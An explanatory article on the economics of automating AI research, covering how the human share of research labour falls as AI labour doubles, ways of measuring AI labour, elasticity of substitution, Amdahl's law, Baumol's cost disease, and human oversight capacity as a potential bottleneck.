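# Fixed human labour in AI research: the shrinking human share and the limits of oversight

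## What human labour and AI labour mean in AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, building and testing new AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now hand much of it to AI agents. These are programs built on a language model that work through a task in many steps, writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. A company with spare computer chips can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon, much faster than it could find a thousand more good researchers.

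This difference has led economists and AI forecasters to consider what would happen if the number of human researchers stayed fixed while the amount of research done by AI systems kept doubling. People would supply a shrinking share of the labour, but their importance need not shrink with it, because a scarce input can limit how fast the rest of the work proceeds. *Human labour* here means the research time of the people who work on AI development, and *AI labour* means the research work that AI systems do. AI labour is harder to count than human labour, which can be measured in hours or number of people.

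### The stages of research and who does them

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research and development into six stages. The title refers to O\*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The first stage is deciding what to work on and how to allocate money and chips. The second is turning the idea into a design for an experiment or a piece of engineering. The third is building the code and datasets, and the fourth is carrying out training runs and tests and operating the hardware they use. The last two are analysing the results and communicating them to the colleagues who will make the next decision.

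Epoch AI splits these stages into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to Anthropic's own work. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was at level 4 on about 26% of the company's AI R&D work, and at level 3 or above on more than 90%. None of the work had reached level 5. Claude did the rating from a sample of internal records, which is a reason to treat the percentages as rough.

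Agents do far more at some stages of research than at others. *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of OpenAI's agents by stage. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what they wrote. Measuring output somewhat understates planning, since a decision that redirects a whole team can fit into one sentence while a routine code change can run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that its staff still choose the priorities, pick out the ideas and results worth following up, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

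METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and came to a similar view in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI speeds up the work mainly by helping researchers, and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of this on trust.

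One person can direct many agents at once. In June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which is possible only when agents run in parallel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The task was to close as much as possible of the gap between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed 23%.

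People chose that problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents did nearly everything after that, including designing every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97% is a success on the chosen problem but not yet a usable advance.

### Counting AI labour

The labour those agents supplied can be measured in three ways. By running time, it was 100 agent-workdays, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running by one agent. By cost, it was $18,000. It could also be measured in *researcher-equivalents*, the human research time that would produce the same result, but nobody knows how long people would have needed to close 97% of the gap themselves.

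A rough comparison is still possible if we assume that a researcher costs a company $2,000 a day (about half a million dollars a year) and that progress on the problem is proportional to time spent.

| Way of counting | Two researchers, five days | The agents | Agents relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 workdays | 100 agent-workdays | 10 times |
| Cost | $20,000 | $18,000 | 0.9 times |
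| Researcher-equivalents | 10 researcher-days | about 42 researcher-days | 4.2 times |

The weakest assumption is that effort is proportional to the share of the gap closed. The estimate of 42 researcher-days is too low if the last part of the gap is much harder to close than the first, and too high if the two researchers spent most of their week getting started.

The exchange rate between the units is not stable either. Anthropic describes another case from the same spring, in which an engineer pointed Claude at a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. The company estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. That is 8 to 12 researcher-days per agent-workday, twenty or more times the rate of about 0.4 in the company's safety project.

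It is easy to slide from one unit to another without noticing. OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, which is a statement about running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, turned this for readers of *Fortune* into "more than three days of research output" for each human day. Output is exactly what running time leaves out: an agent that spends six hours on a dead end has still run for six hours. Cost makes the same agents look much smaller. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, or roughly a third of the $2,000 assumed above. (At the 90th percentile the figure was over $7,000, so the median hides a lot.)

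Measuring AI labour by cost can also hide growth over time. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A team that spends the same amount two years running could therefore buy about 13 times as much work of the same quality in the second year, but a count in dollars would show no change.

Economic models mostly need AI labour measured in researcher-equivalents, the only unit that can sensibly be added to human labour, but also the hardest to measure. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's chips could generate in a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research tasks. The result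 is 20 million researcher-equivalents, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate applies only if AI systems come to do research at expert level and cost no more to run than today's, so it describes a possible future workforce, not OpenAI's current one.

### Why models hold human labour fixed

Models of AI progress often hold human labour constant, and sometimes the stock of chips as well. One reason is that both grow slowly compared with the pace of software improvements. A researcher needs years of training, but a company can put a better model to work on R&D almost as soon as it exists. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They expect that after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would enlarge the AI research workforce 100-fold within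 months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor. If a software feedback loop finishes within months, the human staff will barely change in that time.

The other reason to hold human labour fixed is that, if other outside inputs are fixed too, any acceleration has to come from the AI. When a company doubles its staff and its progress speeds up, nobody can tell from that alone how much AI contributed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as occurring when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies the version driven by software improvements alone, which some authors call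 a software intelligence explosion.

This standard is demanding because ideas get harder to find as a field uses up its easy discoveries. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Progress by a fixed staff without AI would therefore slow down, and AI labour has to offset that slowdown before it can accelerate progress.

The assumption that human labour is fixed is false at present, because staff numbers at the leading AI laboratories are growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the growth of OpenAI's total staff at about 2.3-fold a year. Tadepalli cites this figure alongside a separate estimate of 2.4-fold for AI laboratories in general. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports annual growth of 2-fold at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind.

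These figures are all counts of employees, many of whom do no research. Epoch AI found from job postings that sales and related work is the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cautions that published staff counts are not directly comparable, because many people at OpenAI hold support roles whose counterparts at Google may not appear in the count of AI staff. Research staff has probably grown more slowly than the headline figure. At the headline rate of 2.3-fold, staff would grow by about half in six months, which is negligible beside a 100-fold rise in AI labour but not beside a doubling.

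### Substitutes, complements and binding constraints

Economists call inputs substitutes when one can replace the other, as when a bus company makes up a shortfall from one diesel supplier by buying the same amount from another. Buses and drivers are complements, because each bus needs a driver. If ten drivers are on shift, any buses beyond the tenth stay in the depot.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures where. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. It is zero for buses and drivers and infinite for the two brands of diesel. A scarce input sets a ceiling on output, however much of the other input is added, only if σ is below 1. If two inputs are equally important and one of them increases 100-fold, output rises about 30-fold with σ at 2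 and 10-fold with σ at 1, but does not quite double with σ at 0.5.

People and agents can be both substitutes and complements. On a task that agents can do, an agent's work replaces a person's. Tadepalli's model treats them as substitutes within a task but treats different tasks as complements, so no amount of extra code makes up for a badly chosen experiment. Adding agents then helps only until the human-only tasks, those that AI cannot yet do, become the bottleneck.

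AI research uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. *Inference compute* runs AI systems, including the agents that do research. *Experimental compute* tests research ideas by training and evaluating models. For example, an agent uses inference compute to devise a new training method and write the code for it, and the company then uses experimental compute to train a small model with the method and see whether it works. To the extent that the same chips can do both, running more agents can mean running fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include both uses in their account of what could stall AI progress. Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli names experimental compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks it leaves out.

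A *binding constraint* is the input whose shortage currently sets the pace, so that more of the others adds little. If a bus company has twelve buses and ten drivers, drivers are the binding constraint, because one more driver puts one more bus on the road. With five more drivers, buses become the binding constraint. The same applies to research, though there it is harder to see which inputs are in surplus. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers made more use of agents. OpenAI's compute had also grown a good deal, so the record alone is not enough to tell which shortage had been holding experiments back.

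Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but it shows only that a severe shortage of labour would limit progress. A bus company with ten drivers could barely operate if it sent nine of them home, but it could not necessarily run ten times the service with a hundred drivers.

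### Doing research and overseeing it

People can be scarce in two jobs, research and oversight. In research, they are needed for the human-only tasks, which today are mostly choosing problems and judging results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to do this, and it depends on expertise, people's time and monitoring tools.

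The two jobs overlap in practice. A researcher who reads an agent's results is both deciding what to try next and checking whether the results are true. But better AI affects the two jobs differently. As agents learn to do more, fewer tasks remain that only people can do, while checking may grow because faster agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also lists effects that could make oversight easier: agents can free researchers' time for it, AI tools can do some of the checking, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes.

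A shortage of human labour also affects each job differently. A project has to wait if nobody can do a human-only task, but a company can use an agent's code even if nobody has time to read it, which may lead to errors later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore distinguish oversight capacity from the oversight a company achieves, which can fall short because of cost or negligence. A shortage of oversight slows the work immediately only if the company or the law requires oversight before work can continue.

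## How the human share falls as AI labour doubles

With the human staff fixed, the human share of research labour depends on two numbers: how much AI labour there was at the start, and how often it has doubled since. Call the starting amount *a*, counted as a multiple of human labour, so that *a* = 0.5 means half as much AI labour as human labour. After *n* doublings, AI labour is *a*·2ⁿ times human labour, and the human share is

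1/(1 + *a*·2ⁿ)

Each doubling of AI labour halves the ratio of human to AI labour, whatever the company's starting ratio. The human share of total labour falls less evenly, because the total includes human labour too. While AI labour is a small fraction of human labour, doubling it barely changes the total, so the human share hardly falls. Once AI labour is many times human labour, doubling it nearly doubles the total, so the human share nearly halves.

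The table starts from three ratios of AI labour to human labour, measured in researcher-equivalents: 1 to 100, 1 to 1, and 3.1 to 1. OpenAI reported the last ratio for August 2026, but in running time rather than researcher-equivalents.

| Doublings of AI labour | Human share, *a* = 0.01 | Human share, *a* = 1 | Human share, *a* = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% | 24% |
| 1 | 98% | 33% | 14% |
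| 2 | 96% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 93% | 11% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 76% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

In the first column, AI labour grows 32-fold over five doublings, and people still supply three quarters of the total. The human share takes between six and seven doublings to fall from 99% to 50%, and the same number again to fall from 50% to 1%. A single doubling can lower the share by at most 17 percentage points, from about 59% to 41%.

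A different choice of units changes *a*, which moves a company up or down its column. Suppose each agent-workday at OpenAI is worth only a quarter of a researcher's day. Then *a* is about 0.8 instead of 3.1, and the human share is 56% instead of 24%. Two more doublings of AI labour would still bring it to 24%. If AI labour doubles every four months, a fourfold error in the exchange rate means a company reaches a given human share eight months earlier or later than estimated. That error is large when describing a company today, but modest in a forecast covering several years if the exchange rate stays constant.

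Total labour follows a similar pattern. Doubling AI labour raises the total by the percentage that AI already supplies: 1% at *a* = 0.01, 50% at *a* = 1 and 76% at *a* = 3.1. Starting from *a* = 0.01, the first five doublings add only 31% to total labour, but the next five multiply it by 8.5. A company could therefore see several years of rapid growth in AI labour with little effect on total labour, then a sudden surge in it, even though AI labour kept growing at the same rate.

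### When the staff grows too

If the company is also hiring, the ratio of AI to human labour grows at the difference between the two growth rates. For example, if AI labour doubles every 4 months and the staff doubles every 10 months, the ratio grows by 1/4 − 1/10 = 0.15 doublings per month, so it doubles about every 6.7 months.

Doubling the staff every ten months is realistic for now. This is growth of 2.3-fold a year, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI's total staff and is probably too high for research staff alone. Starting from *a* = 3.1, two years at these rates would reduce the human share of labour to 2.6%, about a ninth of its starting value. That is still about five times the share with a fixed staff (0.5%).

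To hold the human share constant, the staff would have to double as often as AI labour does. If AI labour doubles every four months, the staff would have to grow eightfold a year, from 1,000 researchers to 8,000 after one year and 64,000 after two. Even when Anthropic was much smaller, it grew only about 3.5-fold in a year, from 85 people to 300, according to The Information. It now has about 5,300 employees of all kinds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and eightfold growth would take it past 42,000 in a year. The share could also hold steady if AI labour grew more slowly. If AI labour took longer than ten months to double while hiring continued at its present pace, the human share would rise.

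### What makes AI labour double

Tadepalli defines AI labour as the computing power available for running AI researchers multiplied by the research work each unit of computing power yields. The growth rate of AI labour is therefore the sum of their growth rates.

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the increase in computing power over those two years at about 17-fold, or a doubling roughly every six months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software also doubles about every six months. If a constant fraction of the chips goes to research agents, the two trends together double AI labour every three months,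 or 16-fold a year. With no new chips, AI labour would double every six months. The four-month doubling time assumed above lies between these two estimates.

The efficiency figure is uncertain. Forethought reached it by splitting the difference between two estimates, each with a known bias. The first, a doubling time of about eight months, measures the cost of training language models and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting. The second, about four months, measures the price of running them, which also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. Tadepalli finds that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The price data that Chan and colleagues cite vary even more, with the cost of reaching a given level of performance falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the task. Even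 at the 9-fold rate, the work that a fixed budget buys would double about every four months.

These price falls show how cheaply a company can match an older model, but companies mostly want their research done by the newest one, which may cost as much to run as its predecessor did. If it does, the same number of agents will do better work for the same money. That still counts as more AI labour in researcher-equivalents, but prices don't show how much more.

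Chips are also getting better at running agents in particular. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. In benchmarks reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 sustains about 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt, compared with about 2,600 for the older H200.

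Faster models do not always increase total AI labour. If a model runs twice as fast because it needs half the computation, the company gets twice the work from the same chips and can run either more agents or faster ones. If the company gets the speed by devoting more chips to each agent, it can run fewer agents, and total labour may not rise. Faster agents may still be useful for work that has to happen in sequence, a benefit that a count of total labour does not capture.

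All of these trends are slower than the recent growth in actual use. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of the agent time OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling roughly every month. Chips and software don't improve nearly that fast, so most of the increase must come from researchers handing agents more work and the company giving agents more of its existing computing power. That can't continue indefinitely, since a year of monthly doublings would take the median researcher's use from about $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. Well before then, growth has to slow to the pace that new chips and efficiency gains allow.

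The growth in a laboratory's supply of chips may slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, whereas OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A laboratory can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its output. If both rates continued, a laboratory that began with a tenth of the world's supply would need all of it in about five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that raising chip production to match would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* suggests that a shortage is likely soon on current trends, especially for agents' long-running work.

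### How many AI workers the chips could run

A laboratory's AI labour at any moment can't exceed the number of AI workers it could run if it devoted its chips to them. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated this number at about 7 million for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

The calculation divides the number of tokens OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day. To estimate the first number, Epoch AI started from the equivalent of about 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running models for users, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion, and the median of the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

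The denominator, the number of tokens equivalent to one worker's day, is much less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing by that gives 80 million workers. But an AI token may be worth less than a human one. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million comes from combining the two methods. An older approach divides the available computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

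Chan and colleagues used the same method to estimate 20 million researcher-equivalents. They assume only about half as many tokens are available each day. Their figure is still higher because they allow 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, while the median estimate of 7 million researcher-equivalents implies about 2.7 million tokens. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from a judgement about how much computation a day of expert work takes.

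Forethought based its estimate on the computing power used to train models. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies. In early 2025 such a company could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and Forethought expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. A copy running day and night at that speed produces nearly five times as many words as a person thinks in a working day. Hundreds of thousands of copies are therefore equivalent to a million or more workers by the thinking-speed measure, which is fairly close to the other estimates.

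Forethought also describes a case where the workforce starts out far smaller. The first AI systems able to do all of AI research might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

These possibilities put a company at very different places in the table. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading laboratories at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Alongside 7 million AI workers, they would supply 0.14% of the labour. Alongside 400,000, the low end of the interval, they would supply 2.4%. In Forethought's slow-thinking case, a few thousand AI experts would work beside perhaps as many human researchers, so the human share would begin near 50%. With chips fixed and efficiency doubling every six months, it would fall to 3% in two and a half years.

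These figures do not describe an existing workforce. The chips mostly serve customers, and the estimates cover only work that AI systems can do. But the figures suggest that chips are not what keeps the ratio of AI to human labour near 3 today. If AI systems became able to do much more of the research, a company could quickly double its AI labour several times by moving chips it already has, though it would then serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

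### A small share and a decisive one

When the human share falls, people may matter less or just as much as before. If the bus company with ten drivers and twelve buses doubles its fleet five times, to 384 buses, drivers fall from 45% of the combined count to 2.5%, but the company still runs only ten buses because each one needs a driver. Human telephone operators also connected a shrinking share of calls as exchanges became automatic, but callers gradually stopped needing them because the new exchanges could do their job.

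In Tadepalli's model, it makes sense to add human and AI labour together only if there are enough people to staff the human-only tasks at the average level for all tasks. Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks that all need attention, and a company has 100 researchers and AI labour worth 310 more. An even spread gives each task 4.1 researcher-equivalents, and the people can staff 24 tasks at that level. If 24 tasks or fewer are human-only, the company can cover every task evenly, and its research capacity is the full 410. If 40 tasks are human-only, each of them gets 2.5 people while the other 60 get more than 5 researcher-equivalents each, so some of the AI labour is wasted on tasks that are already well covered.

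Total labour therefore measures research capacity only if human-only tasks make up no more of the research than people make up of the labour. This condition gets harder to meet each time AI labour doubles. After five doublings, the same 100 people work beside AI labour worth 9,920 researchers. They can provide average staffing for only one task in a hundred, so AI must be able to do the other 99 for total labour to measure research capacity.

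## Economic theory: when a fixed human input limits research

A company with 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 9,920 more researchers has about 100 times the labour it had without AI. Its research capacity may have grown 100-fold or only a few-fold, depending on which tasks the AI can do and how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

We can compare the possibilities by setting the human staff at L = 1 and defining a research capacity of 1 as what that staff could do without AI. AI labour starts at X = 3.1, which is OpenAI's ratio if an agent-workday is worth a researcher's day, and reaches 99.2 after five doublings.

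### When AI can do every task

If AI can do everything a researcher does, research capacity is L + X. It rises from 4.1 to 100.2 over the five doublings, and by the end a company that lost its entire human staff would lose 1% of its capacity. In this case the human share of labour also measures how much of the company's research capacity depends on people.

The standard growth models of research add up all research effort. Tadepalli objects that this lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre model could replace a good one, even if there were tasks that none of the copies could do.

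### When some tasks need people: Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code, which AI can do, and the other five choosing the question and judging the results, which AI can't. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take five days, so faster AI coding can at most double the number of projects the researcher finishes in a year.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and they use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a share α of the work *s* times as fast as before, the whole job goes

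1/((1−α) + α/*s*)

times as fast. With α at one half, a tenfold speed-up of the automated part makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 1.98 times as fast. The limit is 1/(1−α), so a staff of L can never do more than L/(1−α). That is 2 if AI can do half the work, 10 if it can do 90%, and 100 if it can do 99%.

The ceiling is the same when people and agents work side by side, provided that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. Each human-only task gets L/(1−α) units of labour, each automated task gets X/α, and the smaller of the two sets the capacity. With half the tasks automated, the company reaches the ceiling when it has as much AI labour as human labour. At X = 3.1 it is well past that point, so five more doublings of AI labour would not increase capacity.

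Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes Amdahl's law slightly differently, as a harmonic mean. In Jones's model, this corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, whereas fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0. The two descriptions are compatible because Amdahl's law takes the harmonic mean of the *speeds* at which the parts of a fixed job get done, while σ in models of research describes whether researchers can change the job itself, for example by doing more analysis to make up for fewer experiments.

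### When one kind of work partly makes up for another

The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict for most research. A laboratory short of good ideas can use cheap coding by AI agents to test five mediocre ones, and one short of people to interpret results can repeat each experiment until the results are easier to interpret. Both are poor substitutes, but they are better than leaving the agents idle.

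Economists usually describe this kind of partial replacement with a *constant elasticity of substitution*, which means that σ stays the same however much of each input there is. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of a great many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. Within a task, AI labour and human labour simply add up. Quality counts as quantity there, so a model that does a task better supplies more AI labour on it. If *r* is the labour on a task, total research is

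R = [sum over all tasks of *r*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, both exponents are negative. A task with plenty of labour adds almost nothing to the sum, while a task with very little labour adds a lot. Because the outer exponent is negative, a larger sum means less research, so the tasks with very little labour limit research the most.

A company that wants as much research as possible should spread each kind of labour evenly over the tasks it is needed for, since extra labour does most where there is least. Each automated task gets X/α and each human-only task gets L/(1−α). Putting these amounts into the sum gives the company's research capacity:

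R* = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The first term in the brackets comes from AI labour and the second from human labour. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the human term is 0.321. When X is 3.1, the AI term is 0.156 and the two terms add up to 0.477. Raising that sum to the power −1.56 gives a capacity of 3.2. After five doublings of AI labour, the AI term falls to 0.017, the sum is 0.338, and capacity is 5.5. With 32 times as much AI labour, the company does about 70% more research. A sixth doubling would add less than 3%.

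With unlimited AI labour, the AI term disappears and the human term alone sets the ceiling:

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

In the example, this ceiling is 5.9, about three times the ceiling of 2 under Amdahl's law. It is higher because abundant work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce work on the others. As σ falls towards zero, the ratio between the two ceilings falls to 1.

### The threshold at which people become scarce

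The capacity formula applies only when there are too few people to give the human-only tasks as much labour per task as the average across all tasks. Otherwise capacity is L + X, as if AI could do every task.

The switch happens when α equals

α* = X/(L + X)

α* is AI's share of total labour, so 1−α* is the human share. Human labour therefore limits research exactly when human-only tasks make up a larger share of the research than people make up of the labour. Both shares are needed to tell whether people are scarce. A human share of 1% is more than enough if one task in 200 needs people, but 24% is too little if half of the tasks do.

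The table gives research capacity for four levels of automation, with σ at 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Capacity at X = 3.1 | Capacity at X = 99.2 | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 4.1 | 23 | 35 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 68 | 367 |
| 99% | 4.1 | 100 | about 134,000 |

At X = 3.1, automating tasks beyond the 76% threshold gains the company nothing, because it has too little AI labour to put on them. At X = 99.2, raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 90% multiplies capacity by twelve. Adding AI labour raises capacity much more when the company also automates a wider range of tasks, and vice versa.

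Human labour starts to bind before it becomes a tight limit. With 90% of tasks automated and X at 99.2, people are scarce, because human-only tasks' share of research is ten times people's share of labour. But capacity is still two thirds of L + X, and doubling AI labour again would raise it by half. With only half the tasks automated, human labour is a tight limit, because more AI labour adds hardly anything to capacity.

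If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people do not become scarce until X reaches 9, about one and a half doublings above 3.1. A laboratory with no human bottleneck this year could therefore have one next year, even if its staff and its list of human-only tasks stay the same.

### How the human value share rises as the human share of labour falls

The value share of human labour is the amount of human labour times what one more unit of it would add to research, divided by total research. In the capacity formula, this equals the human term divided by everything in the brackets. With half the tasks automated and X at 3.1, the value share is 0.321/0.477, or 67%. After X doubles five times to 99.2, the value share rises to 0.321/0.338, or 95%, while the human share of labour falls from 24% to 1%.

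Human labour's share of the value rises because the value of a unit of AI labour, relative to a unit of human labour, falls faster than the company adds units. At X = 3.1, one more unit of human labour would add about six times as much research as one more unit of AI labour. At X = 99.2, it would add nearly 1,900 times as much. Between those two points, the amount of AI labour grows by a factor of 32, while its relative value per unit falls by a factor of almost 300. With σ at 0.61, each doubling of AI labour cuts its total value relative to human labour by about 36%.

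A value share of 95% for people measures how research would respond to a small change in the amount of human labour. A company in this position would get nearly 10% more research from hiring 10% more people, and about 0.5% more from adding 10% to its AI labour. The 95% does not mean that people did 95% of the work or would be paid 95% of the budget.

The result depends on σ being below 1. The value of human labour relative to AI labour is

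((1−α)/α)^(1/σ) · (X/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

When σ is 1, the second exponent is zero, so the human value share equals the share of human-only tasks, however much AI labour there is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses this case in its model of how AI affects firms' choice between radical and incremental research. When σ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so more AI labour lowers the human value share.

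The human value share also falls if AI can do every task, whatever σ is. One more unit of human or AI labour then adds the same amount of research, so the human value share equals the human share of labour and falls with it from 24% to 1%. Automating more tasks moves a company towards this outcome. At X = 99.2, the human value share is 95% with half the tasks automated, 76% with three quarters, 34% with nine tenths and 1% with 99%.

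If a company keeps adding AI labour while the list of human-only tasks stays the same, people's value share can fall and then rise. With 90% of tasks automated, it falls from 24% at X = 3.1 to 10% at X = 9, where people become scarce, and then rises to 34% at X = 99.2. A decline in people's importance over a year or two would therefore not show that the decline will continue.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

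In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that are hard to improve take up a larger share. Overall growth then depends more and more on the industries where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and the rising human value share in AI research is an example of it.

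Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined Baumol's idea with automation. In their model, automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while having more machines per worker lowers it, because the machines' output gets cheaper. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet the machines' share of income levels off at about a third and people still earn the rest. Tadepalli's model has almost the same structure, with computing power in place of machines. Aghion and colleagues also give the threshold condition α < α* in another form: automation raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour.

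A task that limits the whole is also called a *weak link*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) connects the term with the "O-ring theory" of development, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies the idea to computers. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Although a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

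The comparison is weak evidence that σ is below 1. If σ were exactly 1 and computers accounted for 4% of the economy, a 100-million-fold increase in computing would only double output, so one would not expect a productivity explosion in that case either.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) has better evidence. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power kept growing enormously. With σ at 1, the share would have stayed the same if computers kept doing the same tasks, and would have risen as they took on more. The fall suggests that σ is below 1, at least for the economy as a whole.

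Benjamin Jones applies the weak-links idea to research with a model in which a laboratory divides its budget between people and machines. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up only 2.25-fold. If they also take over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, the limit is 4-fold, and if they take over 90%, it is 225-fold. Automating more tasks therefore matters far more than improving machines at the tasks they already do.

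With a fixed staff, each of these limits would be a third lower, at 1.5, about 2.7 and 150. Jones holds the budget constant, so a laboratory whose machines have become almost free can spend the savings on hiring, and its human labour grows by half. The limit of 1.5 matches a result for the whole economy from Charles Jones's work. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports his finding that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%.

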